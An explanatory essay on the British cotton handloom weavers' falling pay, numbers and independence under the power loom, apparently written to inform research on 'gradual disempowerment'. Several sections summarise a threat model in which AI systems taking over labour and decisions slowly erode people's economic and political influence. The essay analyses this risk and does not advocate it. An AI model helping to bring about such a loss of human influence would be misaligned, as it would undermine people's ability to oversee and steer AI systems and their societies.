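# What the history of the handloom weavers implies for gradual human disempowerment by AI

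## What are handloom weavers and gradual disempowerment?

Handloom weavers wove cloth on looms worked by hand and foot, mostly in their own homes. In the British cotton industry, they were paid by the length of cloth, not by the hour or week. Cheap machine-spun yarn made the trade prosperous in the last decades of the eighteenth century. Then the weavers' pay collapsed while factory owners were bringing in power looms, which ran on water or steam. There were still 200,000 to 250,000 cotton handloom weavers in the early 1830s, about as many as there had ever been, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024).

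The idea of gradual disempowerment comes from research on the risks of AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes it as a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over work and decisions that now depend on people. It does not require a sudden takeover or a plot. The weavers are a useful comparison because they lost income and independence over decades while most of them still had work. The comparison is imperfect because they were one trade in an economy that still needed human labour almost everywhere else.

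### How cotton cloth was made

Making cloth took two main steps, spinning and weaving. Before the machines, women and children in Lancashire, the county in north-west England where the industry was concentrated, beat the raw cotton with willow switches to clean it, combed the fibres straight with wire brushes and spun them into yarn. The weaver stretched one set of threads, the warp, lengthwise on the loom. A treadle lifted and lowered alternate warp threads while a shuttle carried another thread, the weft, across them. Weavers also had to coat the warp with flour paste so that it would survive the strain. This "dressing", including the wait for it to dry, took almost a third of a weaver's time, according to Cottontown's *The Handloom Era Domestic Textile Production*, a local history page.

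The work occupied whole households. In *On Power Looms* (1828), William Radcliffe recalled from his childhood that his father and elder brothers wove, while his mother taught him to card and spin, which he did until he was big enough for a loom. Many women also wove. The supply of yarn limited everyone's work. Radcliffe reckoned that it took six to eight people to prepare and spin enough for one weaver.

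In the early eighteenth century many weavers bought their own materials and sold their own cloth at market. According to Chapman's *The Lancashire Cotton Industry* (1904), merchants then began to hand out ready-prepared warps (the lengthwise threads), and later the weft as well, and to pay only for the weaving. One reason was the warping mill, which prepared warps efficiently but was too bulky for a cottage, where it would have stood idle most of the time. Village middlemen began to distribute yarn and collect cloth. Most weavers still worked at home and set their own hours, but by 1800 the merchants, who were then called "manufacturers", owned the material and found the buyers, and some weavers no longer owned their looms.

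Samuel Bamford's *Autobiography of a Weaver* (1849) describes how weavers and merchants dealt with each other. As a boy, Bamford walked with his uncle from Middleton to a Manchester warehouse, each carrying a bag of finished cloth over his shoulder. They waited on a bench until the "putter-out", the merchant's employee, had checked the cloth and given them new yarn, then collected their money at the counting-house. If the work was faulty, the putter-out showed them the fault and usually just cautioned them. Bamford was writing some fifty years later, when arbitrary deductions from pay had become common, and he may have remembered the old days kindly. Even so, he records that older weavers already thought the masters had grown proud and distant.

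The economic historian Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, reduces the arrangement to a formula:

weekly income = (price of a piece of cloth − cost of its yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces woven per week

A good weaver wove about two 29-yard pieces of a standard printing cloth a week. The weaver's income was what remained of the cloth's price after everyone else had been paid, so a small change in the price could change that income a lot. Allen estimates that a piece sold for an average of 279 pence between 1800 and 1814. If weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage, it would have sold for 249 pence. With other costs unchanged, a fall of about 11 per cent in the price of cloth was therefore enough to reduce a weaver's earnings to a labourer's.

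### What the machines changed

Spinning was mechanised before weaving. Acemoglu and Johnson report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours after Samuel Crompton's spinning mule appeared around 1780, and 300 by about 1795. Yarn became cheap, cloth became cheaper, and sales grew enormously. But weavers still had to turn all of that yarn into cloth on handlooms, so the labour shortage moved from spinning to weaving.

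This was the "golden age" of the weavers, which Acemoglu and Johnson date from about 1780 to 1800 and Radcliffe from 1788 to 1803. In Radcliffe's neighbourhood, people put windows into old barns and cart-houses to make room for looms, and families brought home 40 to 120 shillings a week. Radcliffe was by then an employer recalling one prosperous district. The boom did not reach everyone. Chapman quotes an Oldham diarist who wrote in 1793 that weavers of fustian, a heavy cotton cloth, could hardly earn enough for necessities. Plain weaving was easy to learn and cheap to take up, so high pay drew in thousands of newcomers, many of them former spinners.

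The power loom grew out of the same shortage. In 1784 a clergyman, Edmund Cartwright, heard some Manchester men complain that there would soon be more yarn than people to weave it, and he began building a weaving machine though he had never seen anyone weave. His looms were never profitable. The first profitable one was William Horrocks's design of 1803, even though its shuttle crossed the cloth only 35 times a minute, allowing for stoppages, compared with 65 for a good handweaver. According to Allen, it could compete because factories ran for twelve to fourteen hours a day, employed women for less than a handweaver earned, and used a separate machine, also patented in 1803, to dress the warp beforehand, so that one weaver with an assistant could mind two looms.

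Allen argues that a machine this slow was worth installing only because handweaving had become so expensive. He calculates that if weavers had earned a labourer's wage, the loom would have needed about 64 crossings a minute to give investors a normal return, a speed that power looms did not reach until 1822. On this account, the weavers' high earnings during the golden age hastened its end. The calculation models only one type of cloth, but it predicts quite closely the speed at which Horrocks's loom actually came into use.

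The machines then improved. In *The Steam Loom* (1823), Richard Guest reported that a fifteen-year-old minding steam looms wove seven pieces of shirting a week, while a very good adult handweaver wove two. He calculated that a factory with 200 looms and 125 workers, most of them under twenty, did the work of 875 handlooms. Guest admired the new looms and expected them to replace the old ones entirely, but his figures are for plain cloth. Weavers kept using handlooms for finer goods for years. Chapman notes, for example, that Bolton had 7,000 to 8,000 handloom weavers in 1834 and only 733 people working power looms.

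Where handlooms and power looms competed, a weaver at home could still weave as many yards as before, but each yard sold for less. Allen's formula shows that the weaver's income absorbed the difference. Weavers who moved to a factory lost control of their hours and pace, which the owner set.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies, states and cultures serve human wants tolerably well. Part of their answer is that people control these systems deliberately, by voting, choosing what to buy, boycotting firms and going on strike. The less obvious part is that these systems have always needed human labour and thought to function, so whoever runs them has had a reason to keep people fed, trained and reasonably cooperative.

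*Gradual Disempowerment* uses a cup of coffee as an example. Shops supply coffee because customers have money, and customers have money mainly because they can do work that somebody will pay for. Similarly, a state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has more reason to educate and consult them than a state that lives on oil revenue. If AI systems did most of the work, businesses and governments would depend less on people, and according to the paper, people would then also find it harder to influence them deliberately. A strike achieves little when the employer can easily replace the strikers, and a consumer without a wage has little to spend. Losses of influence in one area would also spread to others, since companies grown rich on AI could use their money to shape law and public opinion.

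The authors distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or state payments, perhaps more comfortably than today, but have less and less say over what the economy produces or where society is heading. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a narrower term, "permanent disempowerment", for cases where people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it, a far harder condition to meet than poverty. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

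The weavers ended up poor in absolute terms, but Kulveit and colleagues do not present them as a precedent. They list weaving among the narrow tasks that earlier machines took over, after which people could move to more complex work. They fear that AI could do the more complex work too. How much we can learn about AI from the weavers depends largely on whether that difference is as great as Kulveit and colleagues believe.

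### Output, pay and power

In a competitive market, wages tend to follow the value of the marginal product of labour, which is the output that one more worker adds, because employers consider that value when deciding whether to hire. Average product, which is total output divided by the number of workers, can therefore rise without wages rising.

Suppose a workshop has room for five handlooms and each weaver makes two pieces of cloth a week. The owner replaces the looms with one large machine. Two people can run it, and each additional person can only fetch yarn and mend faults, which saves one piece a week.

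| Invented example | Handlooms | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Output with four workers | 8 pieces | 19 pieces |
| Output with five workers | 10 pieces | 20 pieces |
| Average product of the five | 2 pieces | 4 pieces |
| Marginal product of the fifth | 2 pieces | 1 piece |

Output per worker has doubled, but the last worker adds half as much as before. If all five do the same job in turn and each earns what the last one adds, their pay also halves.

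This can happen, but it does not always. In the Cobb-Douglas production function, a common economic model of a whole economy, marginal product is always a fixed fraction of average product, so the two rise together. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that nothing guarantees this relation in reality, and that automation in particular tends to widen the gap between them. A machine can still raise wages if sales grow enough to create more work in the steps that remain manual, as happened to weavers when spinning was mechanised. It can also raise wages if it creates new tasks that need people.

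Labour share is the fraction of income that goes to workers. In the same workshop, leaving aside yarn and rent, the five weavers first received the value of all ten pieces, or 100 per cent. With the machine, they receive the value of five pieces out of twenty, or 25 per cent. US labour share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues.

An outside option is the best living a worker could get by leaving. If a nearby farm pays the equivalent of one and a half pieces a week, the workshop can keep workers for one piece a week only when the farm is not hiring.

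Bargaining power is the ability to win better terms because the other side would lose something if you refused to work. The owner of the workshop loses one piece a week if a single worker walks out but twenty if all five do, so the workers' bargaining power depends heavily on whether they can act together. British weavers had no legal right to bargain collectively in the early decades of the nineteenth century, and Acemoglu and Johnson add that fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832.

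The number of workers did not reflect any of this. Acemoglu and Johnson use estimates that Britain had 184,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1806 and 240,000 in 1820, by which time their real earnings had fallen to about a quarter of the golden-age level. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes an 1840 report in which a Mr Hickson visited a factory with 620 power looms running in a single room. He was not surprised that handweavers earned so little, but he was astonished that, by all the testimony he heard, nearly as many handlooms were still at work on cotton as there had ever been.

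Employment statistics are also among the first things people check when they ask whether AI is displacing people. If advanced AI put workers in general through what the weavers went through, how long would the number of human jobs still look healthy?

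## What happened to the weavers' numbers, pay and independence?

Between 1806 and 1830, a cotton weaver's typical weekly earnings fell by more than two thirds, even as the number of weavers grew by almost a third. The table gives the main figures as Acemoglu and Johnson print them. Earnings are in old pence (d), with 12 pence to the shilling and 20 shillings to the pound.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Their weekly earnings | Cotton factory workers | Their weekly earnings | Power looms |
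|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | – | 60,000 | – | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240d | 90,000 | 121d | – |
| 1813 | 212,000 | – | 107,000 | – | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99d | 126,000 | 124d | 14,150 |
| 1830–31 | 240,000 | 75d | 187,000 | – | – |
| 1833 | 213,000 | – | 208,000 | – | about 100,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | – | 259,000 | – | – |
| 1850 | 40,000 | – | 331,000 | – | – |
| 1862 | 3,000 | – | 452,000 | – | – |

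A dash marks a year for which Acemoglu and Johnson print no number. The figures for workers and earnings come from G. H. Wood, who published a series of articles on cotton wages in 1910. His count of factory workers includes spinners. Only 11,000 of the factory workers wove cloth in 1820, and 75,000 in 1833.

### How many weavers there were

Nobody counted the weavers every year. Wood gives exactly 240,000 for 1820, 1823, 1824, 1825 and 1831, which looks like one estimate carried forward. Allen also puts the peak close to a quarter of a million, around 1810 to 1820. In *The Hand-loom Weavers* (1969), a detailed study of the Lancashire trade, Duncan Bythell was wary of the early figures but thought that 200,000 to 250,000 would not overstate the peak. Perhaps another 50,000 people helped the weavers without appearing in the count. Much of the evidence about the weavers comes from parliamentary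 committees, which investigated the trade repeatedly. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond worked mostly from letters between the government and local magistrates and informants, and Acemoglu and Johnson find that these separate sources support the same broad pattern.

Acemoglu and Johnson give a total of 336,000 cotton workers in 1820, but their figures for handloom workers (240,000) and factory workers (126,000) add up to 366,000. This is probably a misprint and does not affect their argument, since their average wage for the whole industry that year, 108d, is correct only with the larger total.

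A more serious difficulty is that people could be counted as weavers when they had no work. The Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'*, an article on a weavers' uprising of 1826, estimates that east Lancashire had about 60,000 handloom weavers in the mid-1820s, or 40 per cent of its population. In the depression of 1825 to 1827, perhaps half to three quarters of the handloom weavers had too little work or none. Wood's employment series does not show this depression, because its total is the same for 1831 as for 1825.

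The number of handloom weavers finally fell in the 1830s and 1840s. By Wood's count there were 188,000 in 1835, when factory workers already outnumbered them, and 53,000 in 1847. Those still weaving by hand at mid-century were very poor. Around 1770, weavers and building labourers in Lancashire earned about the same. Allen finds that by the middle of the nineteenth century the labourers earned three to four times as much.

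The table makes the speed of the trade's decline look more certain than it is. According to Wood, the number of weavers fell by more than 100,000 between 1831 and 1839. But witnesses in Hickson's 1840 report, quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*, thought that nearly as many looms were at work as ever. Both accounts could be roughly right if many looms stood idle for part of the year, but the evidence is inconclusive.

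Historians also disagree about how and when the trade ended. Thompson (1963), in *The Making of the English Working Class*, argued that the weavers died out, some of old age and others early because of poverty, and that no newcomers replaced them. According to the Open University, later historians have disputed his explanation and shown that the weavers disappeared later than he claimed, though hardly anyone has tested his claim about early deaths in the archives. A slow decline would fit the wider pattern in British industry. Timmins (1993), in *The Last Shift*, a study of handloom weaving's decline in Lancashire, takes up economic historians' finding that even in the mid-nineteenth century only a few sectors had adopted steam-powered machinery and factories employed relatively few people.

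### What they earned

Weavers' incomes varied with skill and effort. Allen explains that Wood and the others who collected contemporary reports usually recorded what a "good" or an "ordinary" weaver earned. The 240d figure for 1806 is therefore typical for a weaver with steady work, not an average over everyone who owned a loom. In a bad year, many weavers earned much less than the series shows.

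Allen's formula gives a second estimate of earnings, based on the price of cloth rather than on people's reports of their own wages. He applies it to a good male weaver who spent nine and a half hours a day at the loom, five days a week. The results match contemporary reports of the general rise and fall, but they show a later and less continuous golden age than Acemoglu and Johnson describe. Weavers of coarse cloth did well around 1780, then earned little more than labourers in the late 1780s and early 1790s. Their earnings surged only from the late 1790s, and stayed above a labourer's for most of the next twenty years.

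In 1806 handloom weavers earned about twice as much as cotton factory workers, and they kept some advantage until 1815. By 1820 they earned a fifth less than factory workers, because their own pay had fallen while factory money wages had barely changed. Acemoglu and Johnson calculate that average pay across both groups fell from 200 pence a week in 1806 to 150 in 1815 and 108 in 1820, while the industry's productivity grew remarkably fast.

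The fall in earnings began before power looms were common. An 1823 account in the Modern History Sourcebook mentions a steam-loom factory built in Manchester in 1806, two more in Stockport soon afterwards, and a fourth at Westhoughton in about 1809. There were only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson note that Edward Baines printed these often-quoted totals in his 1835 history of the cotton trade. If so, the totals cannot have originated, as Acemoglu and Johnson think, in the 1840 reports of a commission on the handloom weavers. Baines added that the number of power looms grew fastest in 1824 and 1825 and had reached at least 100,000 by 1833.

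Several sources therefore look for another cause of the early distress. In 1813, when 10,000 weavers went on strike, the power loom was still in its infancy, and *The Industrial Revolution* concludes that machinery could not have been to blame. Schulze-Gaevernitz, in *The Cotton Trade in England and on the Continent*, notes that Parliament was already investigating the weavers' distress in 1808. He blames exports of English yarn, which allowed weavers on the Continent, where food was cheaper, to undercut English ones. The weavers complained of competition among their employers. They declared in a petition, reported in May 1834 in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, that any one manufacturer could cut wages and all the others had to follow. Cottontown likewise describes the putters-out as undercutting each other ruthlessly, so that weavers worked longer and longer for less.

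By 1820 there were 14,150 power looms. If each did the work of about four handlooms, as Guest's figures from 1823 imply, they replaced some 60,000 handlooms, equal to a quarter of the number of weavers. But earnings had already fallen a long way by then. The simplest reading is that an overcrowded trade and cut-throat competition began the fall, and that the power loom deepened it and ruled out a recovery. In *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers and the state of Industry* (1827), the Select Committee on Emigration called the shift from hand to power looms gradual but certain, and named it as a cause of distress in the manufacturing districts on top of the ordinary surplus of labour.

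### What the earnings bought

In its 1835 report, the House of Commons select committee on the weavers' petitions measured their pay in food. In 1797–1804 a weaver's weekly income of nearly 27 shillings would have bought 100 lb of flour, 142 lb of oatmeal, 826 lb of potatoes or 55 lb of butcher's meat, an average of 281 lb. By 1818–25 the average had dropped to 103 lb, according to Acemoglu and Johnson.

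This is an odd measure, because the four quantities are alternatives and the potatoes outweigh everything else. Schulze-Gaevernitz reprints the flour and oatmeal figures separately, with the money wages, from evidence given to the committee's predecessor in 1834. They refer to weavers in Bolton:

- In 1797–1804 they earned 26s 8d a week, worth 100 lb of flour or 142 lb of oatmeal.
- In 1818–25 they earned 8s 9d, worth 48 lb of flour or 64 lb of oatmeal.
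- In 1825–32 they earned 6s 4d, worth 38 lb of flour or 48 lb of oatmeal.

By 1818–25 the money wage had fallen by two thirds and the committee's average by 63 per cent, but the amount of flour the wage could buy had fallen by only about half, because flour had become cheaper. Any of these falls would be disastrous for a household. There is some reason to look beyond flour, since the official reports that Schulze-Gaevernitz used describe the weavers as living almost entirely on potatoes and oatmeal.

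John Maxwell, the weavers' main advocate in Parliament, misstated the figures in a speech recorded in Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers*. He told the Commons that one "very intelligent" weaver's wages in 1797 would have bought 281 lb of flour in addition to all the other necessaries of life. That was nearly three times what the wage could buy, even if the weaver had spent all of it on flour. Maxwell added that by 1834 the same man worked two more hours a day and earned 5s 6d a week, enough for 81 lb. His speech also suggests that the famous 281 lb figure came from a single witness. Wood's earnings series is very close to the Bolton figures (240d against 20 shillings around 1806, 75d against 6s 4d around 1830), so the two may not be independent.

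Modern historians use price indices that cover rent, clothing and fuel as well as food. The two leading indices for this period differ mainly in how they price bread. Gregory Clark's estimates the price from that of wheat, while Allen's uses recorded prices for a standard loaf of legally defined quality. The choice of index changes estimates of British workers' real wages a good deal, but the weavers' real earnings fall steeply with either one. Acemoglu and Johnson, using Allen's index, find that they fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820.

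Their larger claim, that real earnings in 1820 were only about a quarter of the golden-age level, depends on how high the peak was. They mention a suggestion that weavers in the golden age earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. The fall is smaller when measured from the Bolton weaver's 26s 8d. His successors in 1818–25 could buy over a third as much food as he could, by the committee's average, and nearly half as much flour. By 1834 Maxwell's witness was down to 29 per cent of his starting point. A quarter is therefore at the low end of the range for 1820 and probably closer to the truth for the 1830s.

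### Differences between cloths and towns

Acemoglu and Johnson, drawing on Bythell, note that handloom weavers' piece rates varied within the year, from year to year and between districts, partly because moving goods was expensive before the railways. Bythell's list of rates for one type of muslin at Bolton, which covers 1795 to 1820, shows them fluctuating but clearly falling after 1800.

Wood collected figures for two other places. Near Colne, in east Lancashire, a family of six with three children could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, 23s 4d in 1820 and 12 shillings in 1833. After rent, loom repairs and similar costs, they had 46s 9d left for food, clothing and everything else in 1814, and 7s 9d in 1833. Near Oldham, pay for a 63-hour week fell from 13s 9d in 1814 to 9 shillings in 1820 and 4s 6d in 1833. Between 1814 and 1820, earnings therefore fell by 55 per cent near Colne and 35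 per cent near Oldham. The size of the fall also depends on the years compared, because earnings fluctuated. The Colne family's income recovered to over 28 shillings in 1821, and in 1826 it dropped from 19 shillings to less than 12 in a single year.

Weavers of finer cloth kept their work longer, but their pay still fell. The Bolton figures are for a cloth that power looms could not yet make, according to Schulze-Gaevernitz, who considered its weavers better off than those who made calico for printing. Their weekly earnings nevertheless fell by about three quarters in a generation. One possible reason is that weavers of plain cloth, as they lost their own work, moved into better-paid kinds of weaving and drove down pay there too. If so, a job can lose most of its pay before any machine is able to do it.

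The change was just as uneven among employers, and some mill owners still used handweavers when it suited them. Early power looms wove poorer cloth, so they spread in patches, according to Power in the Landscape's *HandLoom Weavers*, a local history of the Yorkshire side of the Pennines. The Sutcliffes, a family of mill owners there, employed hundreds of handweavers in the 1820s and 1830s, some in nearby townships such as Heptonstall and others across the county border through an agent in Colne.

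### Did the weavers exaggerate?

Much of the evidence exists because weavers were asking Parliament for help, and they had every reason to describe their condition at its worst. Their supporters inflated the numbers. Hansard reports that in the debate where Maxwell quoted the 281 lb of flour, he said the interests of a million people were at stake, and Lord Dudley Stuart said 800,000 people lived by weaving. Cotton never had more than about 250,000 handloom weavers. The speakers may have included families and the weavers of wool, linen and silk, but they did not say so.

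Opponents also questioned the evidence. Charles Poulett Thomson, who spoke against Maxwell's bill to regulate wages, complained that the committee had filled three large volumes, and that the testimony would have carried more weight if the questions had been shorter and the answers longer. His criticism was fair if committee members were leading the witnesses. In 1834 another member had told the Commons that the distress was nearly over and that wages had risen by 10 to 12 per cent. A supporter of the weavers replied, according to Hansard, that plain-cloth weavers cleared no more than about 4 shillings a week on average. A rise of that size would have added about fivepence a week.

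People with less to gain gave much the same account. In March 1834, Colonel Robert Torrens presented petitions from Bolton asking for an inquiry into the distress. Hansard records that 10,000 people signed the first, the town's magistrates and clergy the second, and forty-five manufacturers the third. The manufacturers may have had their own motives, since a floor under wages would also have protected them from competitors who paid less. The support of the magistrates and clergy is harder to dismiss. The Hammonds also found confirmation in letters from people who had no sympathy for the workers. The exact size of the fall remains open to argument, but there is no good reason to doubt that it was very large.

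Longer hours cause an error in the opposite direction. As piece rates fell, weavers probably wove more cloth to make up some of the loss. Weekly earnings would then have fallen less than pay per yard or per hour, so the table makes the change look milder than it was for weavers.

### The loss of independence

Thompson complained in his preface that economic historians tended to see working people as a labour force or as data for statistical series. He wanted to recover what these people, including those in dying trades, had tried to do and how they had understood their lives. He put "obsolete" in quotation marks when he applied it to the handloom weaver. No statistical series exists for the weavers' independence, so the evidence for its loss consists of descriptions, many by people looking back on better times.

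Acemoglu and Johnson report the general view that weavers worked about four days a week in the golden age, and fourteen to sixteen hours a day for six days a week by the 1830s. The Open University also gives sixteen-hour days for east Lancashire in 1826. No overseer imposed those hours. A weaver working at home could in principle still stop whenever he liked, but he could not afford to at the new piece rates, so his formal freedom over his time was of little use to him.

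Weavers also lost the chance to become manufacturers. Radcliffe recalled that in his youth any industrious and careful young man could, after a few years, save enough from weaving to set up as a manufacturer himself. By the 1830s, according to Schulze-Gaevernitz, most weavers rented their looms or were heavily in debt for them, which left them at the mercy of employers who were often struggling too. According to evidence given to the 1835 committee, an employer would say that he had no work to give and would rather leave the cloth unwoven, but that the weaver could have some work if he took a shilling less, and a hungry weaver would accept.

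Employers were also better able to act together. Contemporary reports cited by Acemoglu and Johnson describe factory owners agreeing not to hire anyone who had quit another employer in the same area. Such an agreement takes away most of the value of being able to quit, because a worker who leaves one mill cannot get a job at another nearby. The law forbade these agreements, but the government did not enforce it against employers. The authorities did jail strikers when weavers organized a strike in 1813.

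Thompson thought the home loom had also held the family together. In passages that Acemoglu and Johnson quote, he describes young children winding bobbins, older ones checking the cloth for faults, adolescents working a second or third loom, and the mother weaving between her other tasks. The family could sit down to eat when it chose, however poor the food, and people could talk or sing while they worked. Mill work broke up this arrangement. It also carried a stigma, because people had once thought of factories as a kind of workhouse for pauper children. Thompson wrote that a man who entered a factory fell "from a self-motivated man, however poor, to a servant or a 'hand'".

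Thompson's sympathetic picture needs some correction. Children worked at the cottage loom too, and the freedom he describes belonged mainly to the man who headed the household. Acemoglu and Johnson accept most of his account but warn against idealising life before the factories. By 1826, according to the Open University, many weavers in east Lancashire had sold nearly everything they owned, and some had little left at home except straw and the loom. They ate oatmeal porridge three times a day.

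Factory owners preferred to hire women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control than the men. A weaver might therefore give up his independence and still find no place in the mill, or see his children hired instead of him. Thompson wrote that the weavers resisted the power-loom sheds "until poverty broke down all defences".

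## Why did so many stay in the trade?

People kept joining the weaving trade, and staying in it, long after its pay began to fall. One reason is that most had few other ways to earn a living. Another is that the less employers had to pay handweavers, the less they gained by replacing them.

### How the trade filled up

According to Chapman, coarse weaving was easy to learn, and weavers who had failed at finer work took it up as a last resort. During the golden age, weaving paid well enough to draw workers off the farms. *The Industrial Revolution* cites a witness who told Parliament in 1808 that farm wages near Bolton had risen from 2s 4d a day because nobody would work outdoors if they could get weaving. Woollen weavers also switched to cotton.

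In *Artisans and Machinery* (1836), the surgeon Gaskell called handweaving the only refuge left for adult labourers since the spread of the factories. He traced its troubles to the boom. In a passage that *The Industrial Revolution* reprints, he argues that farm labourers, who were used to low wages, agreed to weave for less than the established weavers did. Master spinners with yarn to spare were glad to employ them, and everyone's rate began to fall. Gaskell idealised the older weavers and looked down on the newcomers, so he may have blamed them too readily, but his account explains how pay could fall before there were many power looms.

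Easy entry to the trade cannot explain how far pay fell. When a well-paid trade is easy to enter, newcomers should bring its pay down to roughly what similar people earn elsewhere, and then stop coming. Weavers ended up earning far less than building labourers. For pay to fall that low, something had to keep pushing the rate down, and something had to stop people from leaving.

### How a machine limits what handwork can earn

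A manufacturer who can get a piece of cloth woven by power for a certain sum has no reason to pay a handweaver more for the same cloth. This puts a ceiling on the handweaver's income:

highest weekly earnings = cost of weaving one piece by machine × pieces a handweaver makes in a week

The machine's cost includes the minder's wages, fuel, repairs and a return on the money invested in the loom and the building. It excludes yarn, which both methods need. The figures below are invented to illustrate the rule.

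| Illustrative example | Rate per piece | Pieces a week | Weekly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine weaves a piece for 2s | 2s | 4 | 8s |
| Machine's cost halves | 1s | 4 | 4s |
| One weaver works half as long again | 1s | 6 | 6s |
| All weavers do so, and the rate drops to 8d | 8d | 6 | 4s |

When the machine's cost halves, the most a handweaver can earn also halves, for example from 8 shillings to 4, even though he weaves as well and as fast as before. If he works 50% longer, he earns only 6 shillings. He would have to double his output to earn 8 again.

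A single weaver can work longer without affecting the market. But if every weaver works 50 per cent more, merchants have 50 per cent more handwoven cloth to sell and have to lower the price to find buyers. In the last row, this cuts the rate by another third, so the weavers are back at 4 shillings despite the extra work. The rate would fall less if customers bought much more cloth when it got a little cheaper, and weavers would then keep some of the gain. It may also fall less where power looms already supply most of the market, because the extra handwoven cloth may replace some machine-made cloth. Longer hours therefore lower the rate most for cloths that only handweavers make.

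Gaskell reprints an 1835 report by delegates of the handloom weavers around Bradford, Leeds and Halifax, who wove worsted, a woollen cloth. The delegates explained that low wages made men weave more to make up the loss, which glutted the market and lowered wages again, "so that the longer a man works, the worse it is for him". But he had to keep working to feed himself and his children.

The delegates called the power loom "the great 'Screw'" because masters who used it could undersell the others by three or four shillings a piece. One kind of piece took an able handweaver six twelve-hour days, and the delegates put average earnings at ten shillings a week at most. If an employer matched the lower price entirely by cutting the weaver's pay, the weaver would have lost about a third of it. The delegates reported that rates had fallen by some 40 per cent since 1828. They were campaigning for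 regulation, but their figures are at least consistent with one another.

Some cotton weavers in Oldham tried to increase their output by weaving two or three narrow pieces side by side on the same loom. Chapman judges that this helped only partly and briefly.

### Why employers kept using handlooms

The cost of machine weaving caps what handweavers can earn, but in an overcrowded trade they may accept less. Suppose a power loom can weave a piece for 1 shilling and handweavers will do it for 10d. The manufacturer then has no reason to buy the power loom, and if the rate drops to 8d, the loom's cost per piece has to fall below that before it is worth buying. Low pay therefore protected the weavers' jobs, and Allen's calculations, described earlier, support this. Had handweavers earned only a labourer's wage, power looms would not have been fast enough to be profitable until 1822.

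In 1839 a Mr Symons, one of the officials who investigated the trade, also reported that power looms could have woven many of the fabrics still made by hand, and that only the "exceedingly low rate of wages" kept them on the handloom. *The Industrial Revolution* cites his report and elsewhere gives the example of blue and white striped and checked cloth for export.

This protection could last only until the machine's cost fell below what a weaver could live on. How soon that happened depended on how good the machines were. Guest's steam-loom minder of 1823 wove three and a half times as much as a good handweaver, and the worsted delegates of 1835 credited each steam loom with two and a half times a handweaver's output. Given these accounts, the historian David Landes's estimate, cited by Acemoglu and Johnson, seems too high. He wrote that by the mid-1820s the power loom had an advantage of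 up to seven and a half to one, and that a boy minding two looms could do fifteen times as much as a cottage weaver. Faster weaving was also not necessarily cheaper. In 1819 the Manchester cotton spinner John Kennedy, quoted by Chapman, still doubted whether the labour saved was worth the cost of the power and machinery.

Early power looms also suited some cloths much better than others. Chapman explains that they needed close watching because they kept running when a thread broke, and that they had to stop whenever the shuttle needed more weft. On plain cloth they beat the shuttle with a steadier force than any person could, and the cloth was so even that dishonest manufacturers stamped handwoven cloth "power-loom". But they were only beginning to take over the finest muslins in the 1830s. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, it was still doubtful in 1840 whether any machine would ever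 weave goods that sold in small quantities or changed quickly with fashion, such as Paisley shawls.

Hickson, the official who was so surprised in 1840 to find the handlooms still at work, offered another explanation. *The Industrial Revolution* reports that he thought the power loom had created a new market almost large enough for everything it made, so demand for handwoven cotton was nearly as great as before. Cheap cloth found new buyers, which allowed machine output to grow rapidly without handweavers having to stop.

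None of this kept their pay up, even in places like Bolton, where they wove a cloth that power looms could not yet make. But according to Chapman, the commissioners who studied the trade in 1839 found that handweavers whose work took unusual skill, or both strength and skill, still earned 20 to 28 shillings a week. These weavers probably earned more because few newcomers could do their work. A weaver whom any neighbour could replace gained much less from making cloth that power looms could not.

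Handweavers also appealed to employers because they bore the cost of their own idle time. Kennedy's other objection to power looms was that the owner had to keep them constantly at work, since he had to pay for the engine and the building whether or not the cloth sold. A manufacturer could therefore run his power looms all year and hand out yarn to cottages only when he had more orders than the looms could fill. In Gaskell, the worsted delegates complained that for three months in winter they had less than two thirds of their usual work, while nearly all the power looms were busy. In the Scottish cotton districts, handwork practically stopped in bad times, according to *The Industrial Revolution*.

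Home weavers could be unreliable, though. A manufacturer might wait two or three weeks longer than he expected for his cloth, and some weavers sold or pawned the yarn. An 1840 report quoted in *The Industrial Revolution* mentions power-woven fabrics that cost slightly more than handwoven ones but could be delivered on time. For some orders, prompt delivery was enough to justify the higher price. Officials also complained that handweavers alternated between very hard work and idleness, "not always involuntary". Perhaps some did spend the slack weeks drinking, but employers who gave out work so irregularly could hardly expect weavers to keep regular habits.

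### Why weavers did not leave

Until the 1820s there were few other jobs. Cotton factories employed 36,000 more people in 1820 than in 1806, fewer than had joined the handweavers. Acemoglu and Johnson write that no other industry was booming, and that enclosure, the fencing off of common land into private farms, probably made it hard to return to agriculture. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, men from similar occupations had already overcrowded linen and silk weaving. In 1827 the Select Committee on Emigration observed that the growing cotton trade had for some time absorbed nearly everyone whom the power loom displaced. Then a slump came, when most other kinds of work were already full.

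The timing of the weavers' exit supports this explanation. Bythell, whom Acemoglu and Johnson cite, found that people left handweaving slowly until factory work of all kinds expanded in the cotton districts from the 1820s. Between 1831 and 1839, the factories gained 72,000 workers as the number of handweavers fell. But factory owners preferred to hire women and children, which closed many of the new jobs to the men who needed them. According to Chapman, the only men usually employed in the power-loom sheds in 1824 were the dressers, who prepared the warps.

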